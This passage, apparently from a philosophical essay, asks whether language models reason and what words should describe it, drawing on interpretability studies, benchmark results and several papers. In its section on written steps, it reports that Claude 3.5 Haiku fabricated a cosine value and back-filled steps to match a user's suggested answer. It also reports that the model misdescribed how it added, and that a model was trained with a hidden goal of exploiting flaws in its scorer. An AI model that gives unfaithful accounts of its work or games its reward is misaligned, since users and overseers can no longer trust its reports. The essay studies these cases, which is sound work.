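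The last-digit pathway is also active outside written sums, as when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" inside the model, its prediction changed to 1998. Ross would say that this is still not adding, because nothing in the pathway applies to every pair of numbers. But the model did more than look up a sum in a stored list, since it had to recognise that finding the year required addition.

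Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) studied four smaller models and found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one illustration, a model was working out 347 + 231 = 578. When the researchers replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity from a sum whose answer ended in 3, the model's answer became 573. In the three models with reported rates, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, so these neurons cannot be the whole mechanism. The main experiments also left out sums that involve carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied carrying in sums of several numbers. It found that a model's internal states were grouped by the next digit of the answer and, within each group, by the number carried into that column. So "I carried the 1" might be closer to the truth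 for some models and some sums than it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 36 + 59.

### Written steps and actual steps

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and then reads it, unlike an explanation given afterwards. The chain can still be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate. The model wrote down a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it. In another version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Since the cosine would later be multiplied by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain led to the new number. With an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

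In the second version, the model did infer that if the answer is 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5, the number before that step must be 0.8. But this answers a different question from the one in the chain, much as a student who has looked up the answer can work back to plausible steps. The written steps can be an accurate record of the computation, a guess, or a valid inference presented as the answer to a different question, so they have to be checked against the computation case by case.

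### Pausing the computation

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) points out that a separate computation produces each token, so an operator could stop a model after any token and restart it a second or a century later without affecting the output. The same is true of a pause between two turns of a conversation or, in principle, during the computation of a single token. But an animal's brain has to keep pace with the world, so a child paused just before catching a ball would miss it.

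Shanahan writes about the chatbots of early 2024 and sets aside later additions such as reasoning, memory between conversations and tool use. But his point should also hold for a reasoning model that works only from its own text, because a chain of thought is just more tokens produced in the same way. Each token depends on the model's weights, the text so far and, if the program picks tokens partly at random, the next random number, and a pause changes none of these. The model may also have stored intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.

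The argument fails if the model depends on something that keeps changing while the model is paused. If it searches the web during its chain of thought, it may find different results after a week's pause. If it has an hour to finish, a pause may use up the hour.

Reasoning that is paused and resumed still seems to be reasoning. The student who proved that two odd numbers have an even sum took a phone call in the middle, and she would have proved the same theorem if the call had lasted all afternoon. Geach denied that a clock could time a thought. One can time every step of a model's work, but the length of the gaps between steps makes no difference to what it concludes. During her phone call, the student still intends to finish, whereas a paused model has no such intention. The model has a stored file, and whoever keeps the file decides whether the model ever continues. That person could also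 load the file onto a different computer, which makes it harder to say what has been doing the reasoning throughout.

### What might be doing the reasoning

Shanahan asks what the word "I" could refer to when a language model uses it. His candidates are much the same as the candidates for what makes an inference, if anything does. Whatever makes an inference should hold the premises, draw the conclusion, and be able to give it up if the premises turn out to be false.

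| Candidate | Holds the premises | Takes the step | Can give up the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, only general knowledge | No | No |
| The computation of one token | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, if the inference is short | No |
| The written chain | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| The conversation, with the model running on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The persona | Yes, as what the character accepts | Only through the model | Only through the model |

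The weights are the same for every user. If one user writes that it rained last night and another writes that it didn't, the same weights help produce opposite conclusions, and neither changes them. The weights are more like the ability a swimmer still has on dry land than like swimming. The physical process in a data centre is no better a candidate for the reasoning, because it may be serving both users at once.

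A language model can make a whole inference while computing a single token, as the Dallas case suggests. But a proof ten thousand tokens long takes many such computations, and no single one lasts long enough to correct a mistake.

The written chain lasts, and it has more influence than an argument printed on a card because it affects what the model writes next. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models are the only AI systems that draw reasonable inferences across most of the subjects people reason about, and that they can do so because natural language leaves out so much. The text of *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as thirty seconds of poor-quality video, and predicting what comes next is much easier with so little irrelevant detail. On this account, language is the medium in which the model thinks. The chain does not do the thinking, however,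 and it gets no further unless someone runs a model on it.

The conversation, meaning the text together with the model running on it, is the best candidate for the bearer of the reasoning. It holds the user's premises, the model draws conclusions from them, and a later message can lead the model to take one back. Its weakness is that people can copy and edit it. Suppose someone inserts the line "I have checked that 91 is prime" into a chain of thought, although 91 is 7 × 13. The model may rely on this line as if it had done the checking. Someone could forge a line in a mathematician's notebook with the same result, but not in her memory. Someone could also copy the conversation halfway through a proof and let the two versions reach different conclusions. It seems reasonable to call these two bearers with a shared past, although nothing like this happens to people.

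The persona is the character that the model plays, usually a helpful assistant. Sherlock Holmes draws brilliant inferences, but Arthur Conan Doyle had to work them out, and likewise the persona can conclude only what the model produces for it. But personas do affect the computation. Researchers trained one model to have a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature representing these flaws was active in all of 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that layout. If reasoning is a matter of commitments, as Brandom holds, the persona may be what has them, because users hold the assistant, not the text or the weights, to what it said earlier.

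Shanahan concludes that users and models can mean different things by "I" on different occasions, so people don't have to choose one meaning. He thinks every candidate for a lasting self fails when examined closely. Reasoning may not need a lasting self, because an inference needs something that lasts from the premises to the conclusion, and a conversation can do that without being a self.

### Two papers on whether models reason

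Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that this ability can be purely behavioural. They point out that children often learn to reason by copying people who already can, and only later understand why the steps work. Reasoning models have likewise learned to imitate someone thinking aloud. They can test a line of thought, find errors in it and learn something from what they have just written. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this imitation is a kind of reasoning, though a brittle one. It lacks common sense, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

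Felin and Holweg argue that models cannot really reason because they have only data, whereas people have causal theories about the world. Kempt and Lavie reply that this underestimates the models, and that most people rely on experience and rules of thumb most of the time. They think the written chain could express an underlying process of symbolic reasoning, but see little reason yet to believe that it does. The Dallas experiments provide some evidence that it does in simple cases, and the cosine problem provides evidence that it doesn't in others.

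Højer defines reasoning more strictly, as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far, up to some maximum length. Training adjusts the rule to fit the patterns in a body of text, but doesn't force it to respect logic. When a model seems to reason, it is reproducing patterns left by people who were reasoning. Højer prefers to call this "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

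He also proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. Suppose a model reads "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained." and gives "wet" a probability of 98% and "dry" 2%. With the premises swapped, it gives "wet" 95% and "dry" 5%. The first measure is how much its predictions shift, which is 0.03 here, even though the order makes no difference to the logic. The second is how far it falls short of certainty, which is up to 0.05 here, even though the conclusion follows. A perfect logician would score zero on both.

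These measures are useful, but the argument around them proves less than Højer claims. A Markov kernel specifies how likely each output is for each input, but not how the model gets from one to the other. The model could be going through Texas, taking a shortcut or doing both. We could also describe a person in a quiz by the probability of each answer to each question, without showing that the person was guessing. Højer is right that nothing guarantees a model will be consistent, though this is also true of people.

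The definition Kempt and Lavie use has the opposite fault. A pocket calculator also solves problems and produces information that its user did not have. If the word "intellectual" is meant to exclude the calculator, it needs explaining, probably by reference to what happens inside the system. Both papers therefore need the kind of evidence that Lindsey and colleagues collect, because Højer could be wrong about a model whose internal steps track which claims support which others, and Kempt and Lavie could be wrong about a model whose steps do not.

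### A challenge from puzzles

Højer cites *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence of models' logical failures. The researchers tested reasoning models on gradually harder puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain size and then failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the correct procedure did not help much.

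In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen argued that the longer answers would not fit within the models' limits. The Apple researchers had asked for every move, and a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the tower with fifteen discs, the models he tried could write it.

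His point about the impossible puzzles is decisive, and someone who can state the general method surely understands the tower better than someone who can only move the discs. But the reply doesn't explain why one model in the Apple study failed a version of the river puzzle that can be solved in only eleven moves, which is too short for a length limit to be the cause.

Models have improved a great deal since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September, under its standard conditions. This result makes it hard to maintain that models like these break down whenever a puzzle is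 new, although the test doesn't repeat the Apple experiment and a score cannot show how a model found its answers.

### Proofs written by machines

Rothschild wrote in 2025 that language models still had trouble with the precise reasoning that logic and mathematics require. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The unreleased model that wrote them was also behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

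Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof against fixed rules. These proofs leave little doubt that the conclusion follows, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Human readers have to check the other manuscripts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians often need months to check a single difficult paper, so a day after the release, the results without a formal proof were still unconfirmed.

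A valid proof is the content of reasoning, and Lean can confirm it without any information about where it came from. A program that printed every possible string of symbols and had Lean check each one would eventually print a proof of any theorem provable in Lean. Nobody would say that this program had reasoned its way to the theorem. But in practice it would never reach an interesting proof. An alphabet of twenty symbols gives about 10¹³⁰ strings of a hundred symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and interesting proofs are much longer than that.

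Whatever produces a long proof of a new theorem can't have copied it or found it by blind search, so it must have some way of telling promising steps from useless ones. This is a large part of what mathematicians do when they reason. However, the ability may belong to a larger system than the model. If the model writes thousands of attempts and the proof checker Lean rejects all but one, the proof's correctness is partly due to Lean.

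The proof also doesn't have to record how anyone found it. Mathematicians often guess a result from a picture or an analogy and work out the proof later, so a mismatch between the written steps and the model's computation would not show that it had failed to reason. A more informative test would be to remove one of the theorem's assumptions and ask the model what goes wrong. A mathematician who understood her own proof could point to the step that no longer works, and might find a weaker theorem that still holds. If the model could do the same, and the change in its computation began with its representation of the missing assumption, that would be good evidence that it had originally drawn the conclusion from that assumption.

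## The words an account of non-biological reasoning would need

Ordinary English makes it hard to report how a model reached an answer without claiming too much. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman's symptoms and picked disturbed vision as the next symptom to ask about. A doctor might tell a colleague, "The model thought about it and concluded that I should ask about her vision."

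"The model" is the subject of both "thought about it" and "concluded", so the colleague will assume that one thing did the thinking, reached the conclusion and now holds it. "Thought about it" describes an activity that lasted a while and that someone could have interrupted. It also suggests an experience, such as turning the symptoms over in one's mind. "Concluded" implies that the model now accepts something and would defend it. The researchers had shown only that internal states associated with pre-eclampsia affected which symptom the model named.

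People can use these words without meaning all of that. Kempt and Lavie recall that owners of early home computers would hear the hard drive working and say the computer was thinking. Someone can also say that a committee thought about a bridge for a month and concluded it was unsafe. The committee is a thinker of a sort, and its thinking took a month, but nobody supposes it had an experience of its own beyond those of its members.

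We can find out how much a speaker means by asking what she expects to happen next. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) gives two examples. Someone who says that the thermostat thinks it's too cold does not expect to discuss the weather with it, but someone who says that ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion expects to be able to discuss tennis with it. The doctor's colleague will probably expect that the model could explain its choice, and would change it on learning something relevant. She can test both expectations, but it is much harder to test whether the model experienced anything.

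### Five questions

Anyone choosing words for reasoning in machines should be able to answer each of these questions without settling the others.

1. **Category.** Is the reasoning an event, a process, a state, or a standing that something has in a practice?
2. **Bearer.** What, if anything, does the reasoning?
3. **Realisation.** What physical activity carries it out?
4. **Correctness.** What makes it good or bad reasoning?
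5. **Feeling and stakes.** Does the reasoner feel anything, and can things go well or badly for it?

"Thought about it" mixes the question of category with the question of feeling, because it describes a process and suggests what it was like. "Ontological event" mixes even more questions if it means the arrival of a new kind of thing, but not if it only means a particular occurrence of reasoning.

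Nouns such as "the model" or "the AI" hide a decision about what the reasoning belongs to. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a subject must maintain its own boundary. On this view, an AI system has no such boundary, because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people decide where it ends. The argument is about conscious subjects, and a conversation can hold premises without maintaining a boundary. But people do decide where "the model" ends, often without noticing whether they mean the weights, the conversation or the persona.

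Careless wording can also easily settle the question of whether reasoning can be separated from the material that carries it out. *Life as Plasmas* cites what Milinkovic and Aru call biological computationalism, the view that a self-organising system has no algorithm separable from its material. Someone who says that a brain and a chip "run the same process" has already rejected this view. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which is about consciousness, avoids the problem by distinguishing a role from whatever fills it, and treats whether living tissue has features that nothing else could copy as an empirical question. The same distinction works for reasoning if one word names the inference and others name the cells or circuits that carry it out.

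Correctness can belong to an answer, to the written steps or to the process that produced them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a correct answer is not enough to support a claim about reasoning, because a system may reach it by a shortcut. It calls for evidence that the intermediate steps are valid too, preferably from mechanical checks such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker.

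Models can confuse the validity of an answer with the validity of the reasoning behind it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), researchers had models assess worked solutions, some of which reached a valid answer by invalid reasoning. Using cases that the model had judged correctly, they trained a simple classifier to tell from its internal activity whether the reasoning was valid. They then applied the classifier to held-out solutions with invalid reasoning but valid answers. As the model worked, the internal signal tended to shift towards the validity of the answer. A model that calls reasoning "correct" may therefore be responding mainly to the answer.

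Something can have feelings without having anything at stake, or the reverse, although ordinary talk about people treats the two together. A bacterium may starve without feeling anything, whereas Chalmers's pure thinker might experience its proof and have nothing to lose. According to *Life as Plasmas*, an AI system can keep changing its computational states without depending on those changes for its existence. If so, it has nothing at stake in the way a cell does, but whether it feels anything remains an open question.

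### Keeping the old words

Functionalists see little need for new vocabulary. If "infer" names a role, then whatever fills the role infers, just as an octopus can be hungry without having a mammal's brain. Chalmers similarly says he would regard schminking as on a par with thinking. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The word "computer" had itself been a job title for people.

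The best argument for the old words is that they help people predict what a system will do. If a doctor says a model *inferred* pre-eclampsia from the symptoms, her colleague knows what to try next, such as telling the model that one symptom has another cause. "The model generated a likely continuation" may be true, but it doesn't suggest any such experiment.

But the old words also lead people to expect too much. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation described carrying the 1, which it had not done. Someone who hears that the model "worked out" the sum will probably trust that explanation. Functionalists can fairly reply that the model fills only part of the role of reasoning, but "worked out" does not indicate which part. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about what language and cognition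 are. If that is right, people can share the word "reasoning" and still disagree about what its role includes.

### Adding a qualifier

One option is to keep the word "reasoning" and qualify it. Kempt and Lavie call what language models do "simulated reasoning" and count it as a subset of human reasoning. They want to distinguish *human-like* from *human-level*, since a process can differ fundamentally from ours without being worse. The distinction is good, but "simulated" is an unfortunate word for it. Simulated leather isn't leather, so many readers will take the phrase to mean that the model doesn't reason, which is the opposite of what Kempt and Lavie mean.

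Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) write of the "abductive appearance" of language models in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it rained. The word "appearance" at least makes clear that the resemblance to abduction is in the text.

The philosopher Rebecca Lowe proposes a stronger qualifier, "zombie", in The Pursuit of Liberalism's *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Lowe thinks that only conscious beings can reason in the ordinary sense of the word, and that AI systems merely produce the outputs that a reasoning person would.

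Lowe's best argument is a thought experiment. An evil scientist takes away your self-awareness for five minutes and makes your brain receive and order some signals, producing a neat set of conclusions. Lowe doubts that you would say you had reasoned. She adds that reasoning matters morally, because someone who reasons about whether to kill and then does it can be blamed in a way that a thing incapable of reasoning cannot.

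The scientist both removed the victim's self-awareness and took control of the steps, and the second may be enough to explain why it seems wrong to say that the victim reasoned. We need a case in which only the awareness is missing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described suddenly having the solution to a problem he had put aside as he stepped onto a bus, in the middle of a conversation about something else. If his mind had been moving from one idea to the next because the first supported the second, it may have been reasoning. Lowe could reply that Poincaré was a conscious being and later checked the result consciously. This may be right, but it only requires the reasoner to be conscious, not each inference, and she would need a separate argument for that requirement.

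A reader who commented on Lowe's essay objects that a word in public use needs public criteria. People correctly judge from what others do and say that they are reasoning, although for all anyone can tell those others might be zombies. This doesn't refute Lowe, because the signs by which we recognise something need not be what makes it that thing. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about atoms. But the objection does count against her phrase "zombie reasoning", which implies that the machine doesn't reason. If the experience that matters is hidden, it is more cautious to say that nobody knows whether the machine reasons. The same reader points out that children can be quite responsive to reasons and still deserve less blame than adults, so blame is not a reliable guide to reasoning either.

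*Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2026) also uses the image of a zombie, but its "r-zombie" is a system that seems to reason without using a valid process. A machine with a valid process and no experience would be a zombie in Lowe's sense but not an r-zombie. A conscious machine that guessed and made up its steps afterwards would only be an r-zombie.

### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith prefers two words to the old one. He uses "reckoning" for the calculating and pattern-finding that computers do extremely well, and "judgment" for deliberation that is committed to the world itself, not just to a representation of it, and for which the thinker takes responsibility.

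Suppose a navigation program directs a driver over a bridge that collapsed this morning. The program has reckoned correctly from its map. The driver sees the gap and brakes, because she cares about the road and uses the map only to travel it. Smith draws on Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn. Smith thinks the approaches to AI known when he wrote would not produce a machine that judges, but he does not argue that no machine ever could.

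This division is useful because it lets us give machines full credit for what they do well without implying that they do the rest. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reason is nothing but reckoning, and Smith argues that this leaves something out.

However, "judgment" combines answers to several of the five questions. It requires a bearer that can take responsibility, a standard of correctness that comes from the world, and something that matters to the thinker. Suppose a better navigation program receives a report about the bridge, works out which other routes the closure affects, and withdraws advice it gave an hour earlier. It has corrected its advice to match the actual road, though it presumably doesn't care whether anyone drowns. Neither of Smith's words describes this, because it is more than reckoning but doesn't meet all his requirements for judgment.

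### New words

Wang and Ji (2025) argue in *AGI as Second Being* that a sufficiently advanced machine would need a category of its own. They call human existence the First Being, and would call a machine a "Second Being" if it met three conditions. It would have to generate new categories and show why they are better than the old ones, coordinate its ideas by giving reasons when they conflict, and sustain its identity over time by explaining its changes of mind. A child meets all three when she invents a rule for a ball game, persuades her friends to accept it and keeps the game going as the rules change. A machine that answered every question by finding the right book in an infinite library would fail the first condition, because it would generate no new categories. Wang and Ji say current AI systems do not meet the conditions.

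The library machine is a good reason to think that performance alone is not enough. Wang and Ji also take it to count against functionalism, which they describe as the view that only a system's inputs and outputs matter. But functionalists also care about what happens in between. Generating, coordinating and sustaining are things a system does, and Wang and Ji suggest experiments to test for them. A functionalist could therefore accept all three conditions and see no need for the term "Second Being". The condition about identity over time is also too strict for a reasoner. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to explain why she has changed her mind since yesterday but still be able to follow a proof.

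The philosopher Rees argues in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* that words such as "agency", "creativity" and "understanding" acquired their modern role between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, when people used them to mark what humans had and machines lacked. AI systems have some qualities from each side, which in his view puts us in "a terrain for which we have no words". People have needed new words for the mind before. Rees cites the classicist Bruno Snell, who found no general word for the mind in Homer, only more specific ones such as *thymos*, roughly a passion that overcomes someone. Words for an inner life came later, with poets such as Sappho.

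Rees has surprisingly little need for new words. He says that AI systems learn, understand logically and have agency. He compares people who deny that these systems are "really" intelligent to pelicans who insist that only pelicans really know how to fly. The comparison is an argument for keeping the old words. His history also fits "reasoning" less well than it fits some of his examples, because philosophers had the idea without needing to contrast people with machines. Aquinas used it to distinguish people from angels.

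New words are more useful when they name something researchers have found. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would label it "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. They also taught a model invented words that users could put in a prompt to control features such as the length of its answers.

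Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a longer description in existing words would work as well as a new word. They reply that describing a house every time we wanted to mention one would be very inconvenient, and that nobody could then form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people will mention often. It gives less support to a label like "reasoning-M", because "house" is useful only to people who already know roughly what counts as a house.

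### Restricting the old words

Shanahan advises using the old words more carefully. He follows Wittgenstein, who suggested looking at how people use a word in their shared life instead of asking what hidden thing it stands for. Shanahan's example is the octopus. In 2022 the British Parliament passed a law recognising octopuses as sentient, following a report that found, with high confidence, that they met seven of eight criteria. Divers had also described years of watching and interacting with them. People changed how they talked about octopuses because of the animals' behaviour and nervous systems, without needing direct access to an octopus's experience.

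Shanahan is mainly interested in consciousness, but he also applies the method to belief. He is wary of saying that a simple chatbot has beliefs, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. He would say that it plays the part of an assistant who has beliefs. He thinks it becomes more reasonable to speak literally of systems' beliefs as they gain ways of looking things up. In his later paper, he warns against giving philosophically central words radically new uses. But he also mentions that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so talk of minds without bodies may be less of a departure from ordinary usage than it seems.

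This approach has the advantage that the vocabulary can change as the evidence does. But role play is a less convincing substitute for reasoning than it is for belief. An actor can play someone who believes the earth is flat without believing it himself, but to play someone who proves a new theorem and write out the whole proof, he needs a proof that somebody has found. If a language model playing a mathematician writes out such a proof and no one else has supplied it, saying that the model was playing a part doesn't explain what found the proof.

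In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give a more political reason for restraint. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, and they call the polysemy strategic when a speaker benefits from more than one at once. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term in a way that evokes its everyday meaning, while being able to retreat to the technical one if challenged. One of their examples is the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. It left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that such prompts elicit reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues stress that glosslighting can happen without intention to deceive.

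In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The pregnancy experiment does fairly well on this test. With neutral labels, it still shows that a description of some inputs activates G1 and that suppressing G1 changes the output from G2 to G3, which is informative. But the labels no longer connect G1 to pre-eclampsia, and that connection made the result look like medical reasoning.

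Technical language can mislead people too. Kempt and Lavie worry that people who think of language models as parrots will underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to the risks of using them. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" is misleading in the same way, because the prediction may depend on a lot of intermediate work. LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors have sometimes helped science, citing the idea of learning from reward, which passed from psychology to computing and then back to the study of dopamine. They object to metaphors that reach the public without the background that experts share.

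Replacing "reasoning" with a more technical-sounding word does not always help. Højer prefers "inference" in its statistical sense, but philosophers use the word for the act in dispute, and engineers use it for running any trained model, such as one that sorts photographs of cats.

### Criteria that leave out the material

Before choosing a word, people might try to agree on what would count as reasoning. According to *"Reasoning" Models, Philosophy of Inference, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, researchers studying chains of thought have made little attempt to define reasoning or to distinguish rational inference from other ways of making decisions.

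In *Who Is About to Reason in Science?*, Kasprowicz reports a talk in which the philosopher Markus Pantsar called for criteria for reasoning that do not depend on whether the reasoner is biological. Pantsar was responding to a double standard in which people often take a model's mistake as proof that it can't reason, but treat a person's mistake as a normal feature of human reasoning. He suggested robustness as a criterion, meaning consistently high performance in a variety of circumstances. The proposal seems to exist only as a talk so far.

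Robustness would rule out a system that had memorised the answers to one set of questions, but it is better suited to measuring how well something reasons than to deciding whether it does. A student who gets every proof wrong when tired is still reasoning. A more promising criterion is whether a conclusion changes appropriately when its support changes, which the rain program failed when the street had a roof. This criterion can apply to a plover, a student or a program.

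Such a criterion does not assume that the material is irrelevant. If only living things ever met it, that would be evidence that reasoning needs life. Someone who holds that life is part of what reasoning *is* could not accept the criterion as a definition, but could still use it to pick out the cases worth arguing about. At the same workshop, Daniel Wenz warned against assuming a sharp line between natural and artificial reasoning. He argued that this assumption leads people either to conclude that the gap is insurmountable or to merge the two until the distinction means nothing.

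### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Category | Bearer | Realisation | Correctness | Feeling and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geach's thought | An act that no clock can time; for Soteriou, an instantaneous event | The person | No bodily activity, according to Geach; he gives no immaterial part instead | Whether the conclusion follows | Play no part in the argument |
| Ross's adding machine | A physical process that Ross says only simulates adding | The machine, if it adds at all | A circuit that fits more than one description | For Ross, the form of addition; for Piccinini, the machine's function | Nothing felt; only the users have a stake |
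| Floating man and pure thinker | One act of self-awareness; a series of steps in a proof | The soul; the pure thinker | Left open, though the pure thinker could be an AI system | For the proof, logic | Chalmers supposes experience but his argument does not need it |
| Living cell | A process of self-maintenance, not shown to be reasoning | The cell, which makes its own boundary | Metabolism | Survival, which is not the standard for a valid argument | Its life is at stake; feeling is disputed |
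| Damasio's patients | Inferring largely intact; deciding impaired | The person | A damaged brain | Logic for conclusions; for decisions, also the person's aims | Reduced emotion, but a job and a marriage at stake |
| Thought after the sun | For "She", a painful waiting; for Negarestani, moves in a practice | A machine like a body; a community of automata | Any mechanism that supports the required abilities | Rules that participants can challenge | "She" requires suffering; Negarestani requires aims but not pain |
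| Language model | Separate computations that someone can pause | Best candidate: the conversation with the model running on it | Circuits, described as features and pathways | The same logic as for people; the written steps may not match the actual ones | No evidence of feeling; no life of its own to maintain |

The cases are most alike in how correctness applies to them. A proof about prime numbers has to meet the same standard whether it comes from a student, a pure thinker or a language model. The cell is the exception, because staying alive is not a kind of validity. Ross's machine raises the separate question of whether anything in the machine makes the standard apply to it.

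They differ most about the bearer, meaning who or what does the reasoning. Elliot was one living person who held the premises, remembered them later, took the blame and felt whatever he could still feel, so one name covers all these roles. With a language model, the conversation holds the premises, the weights store the general knowledge, and the user may blame the persona. In Negarestani's account, an automaton can make a claim only within a community.

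The cases also show that "reasoning" covers more than one category. The student was *proving* the theorem for seven minutes, *concluded* that it was true, and afterwards *believed* it for a reason. These verbs are more useful than the noun because a machine might do one of these things without the others.

A word for reasoning should not imply feeling or stakes, because both vary so much between the cases. The patients felt less than other people but could still infer. No one has shown that the cell infers anything, even though its survival is at stake.

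### Rewriting the sentence

The doctor can now replace her sentence piece by piece. Instead of "the model", she can name Claude 3.5 Haiku and mention the description of the patient, since the weights alone would not have produced this answer. Instead of "thought about it", she can report that internal states associated with pre-eclampsia became active, although nobody had used the word. The evidence for "concluded" is that suppressing these states led the model to ask about appetite instead. This gives her:

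"When Claude 3.5 Haiku read the patient's symptoms, it represented pre-eclampsia, which helped cause its answer that I should ask about disturbed vision."

Ross would object to "represented", because he thinks no physical state is definitely about one thing. To satisfy him, the doctor could write that the model "entered a state that usually occurs with text about pre-eclampsia". Neither wording implies that the model felt anything, that it had a stake in the patient's health, or that it would remember her tomorrow.

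If the doctor had seen only a written chain of thought, she would have to say less: "The model wrote out some steps and then named disturbed vision." She should not replace "and then" with "and so". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes the remark that much of the text in these chains isn't useful and can be removed.

To use "inferred", she would need a further test, such as telling the model about a drug that raises blood pressure. Its answer would have to change appropriately, and its representation of the drug would have to cause the change. If this also worked for other symptoms and illnesses, she could reasonably say, "The model inferred from the symptoms that pre-eclampsia was likely," though she would still have no evidence that it had spent any time wondering.
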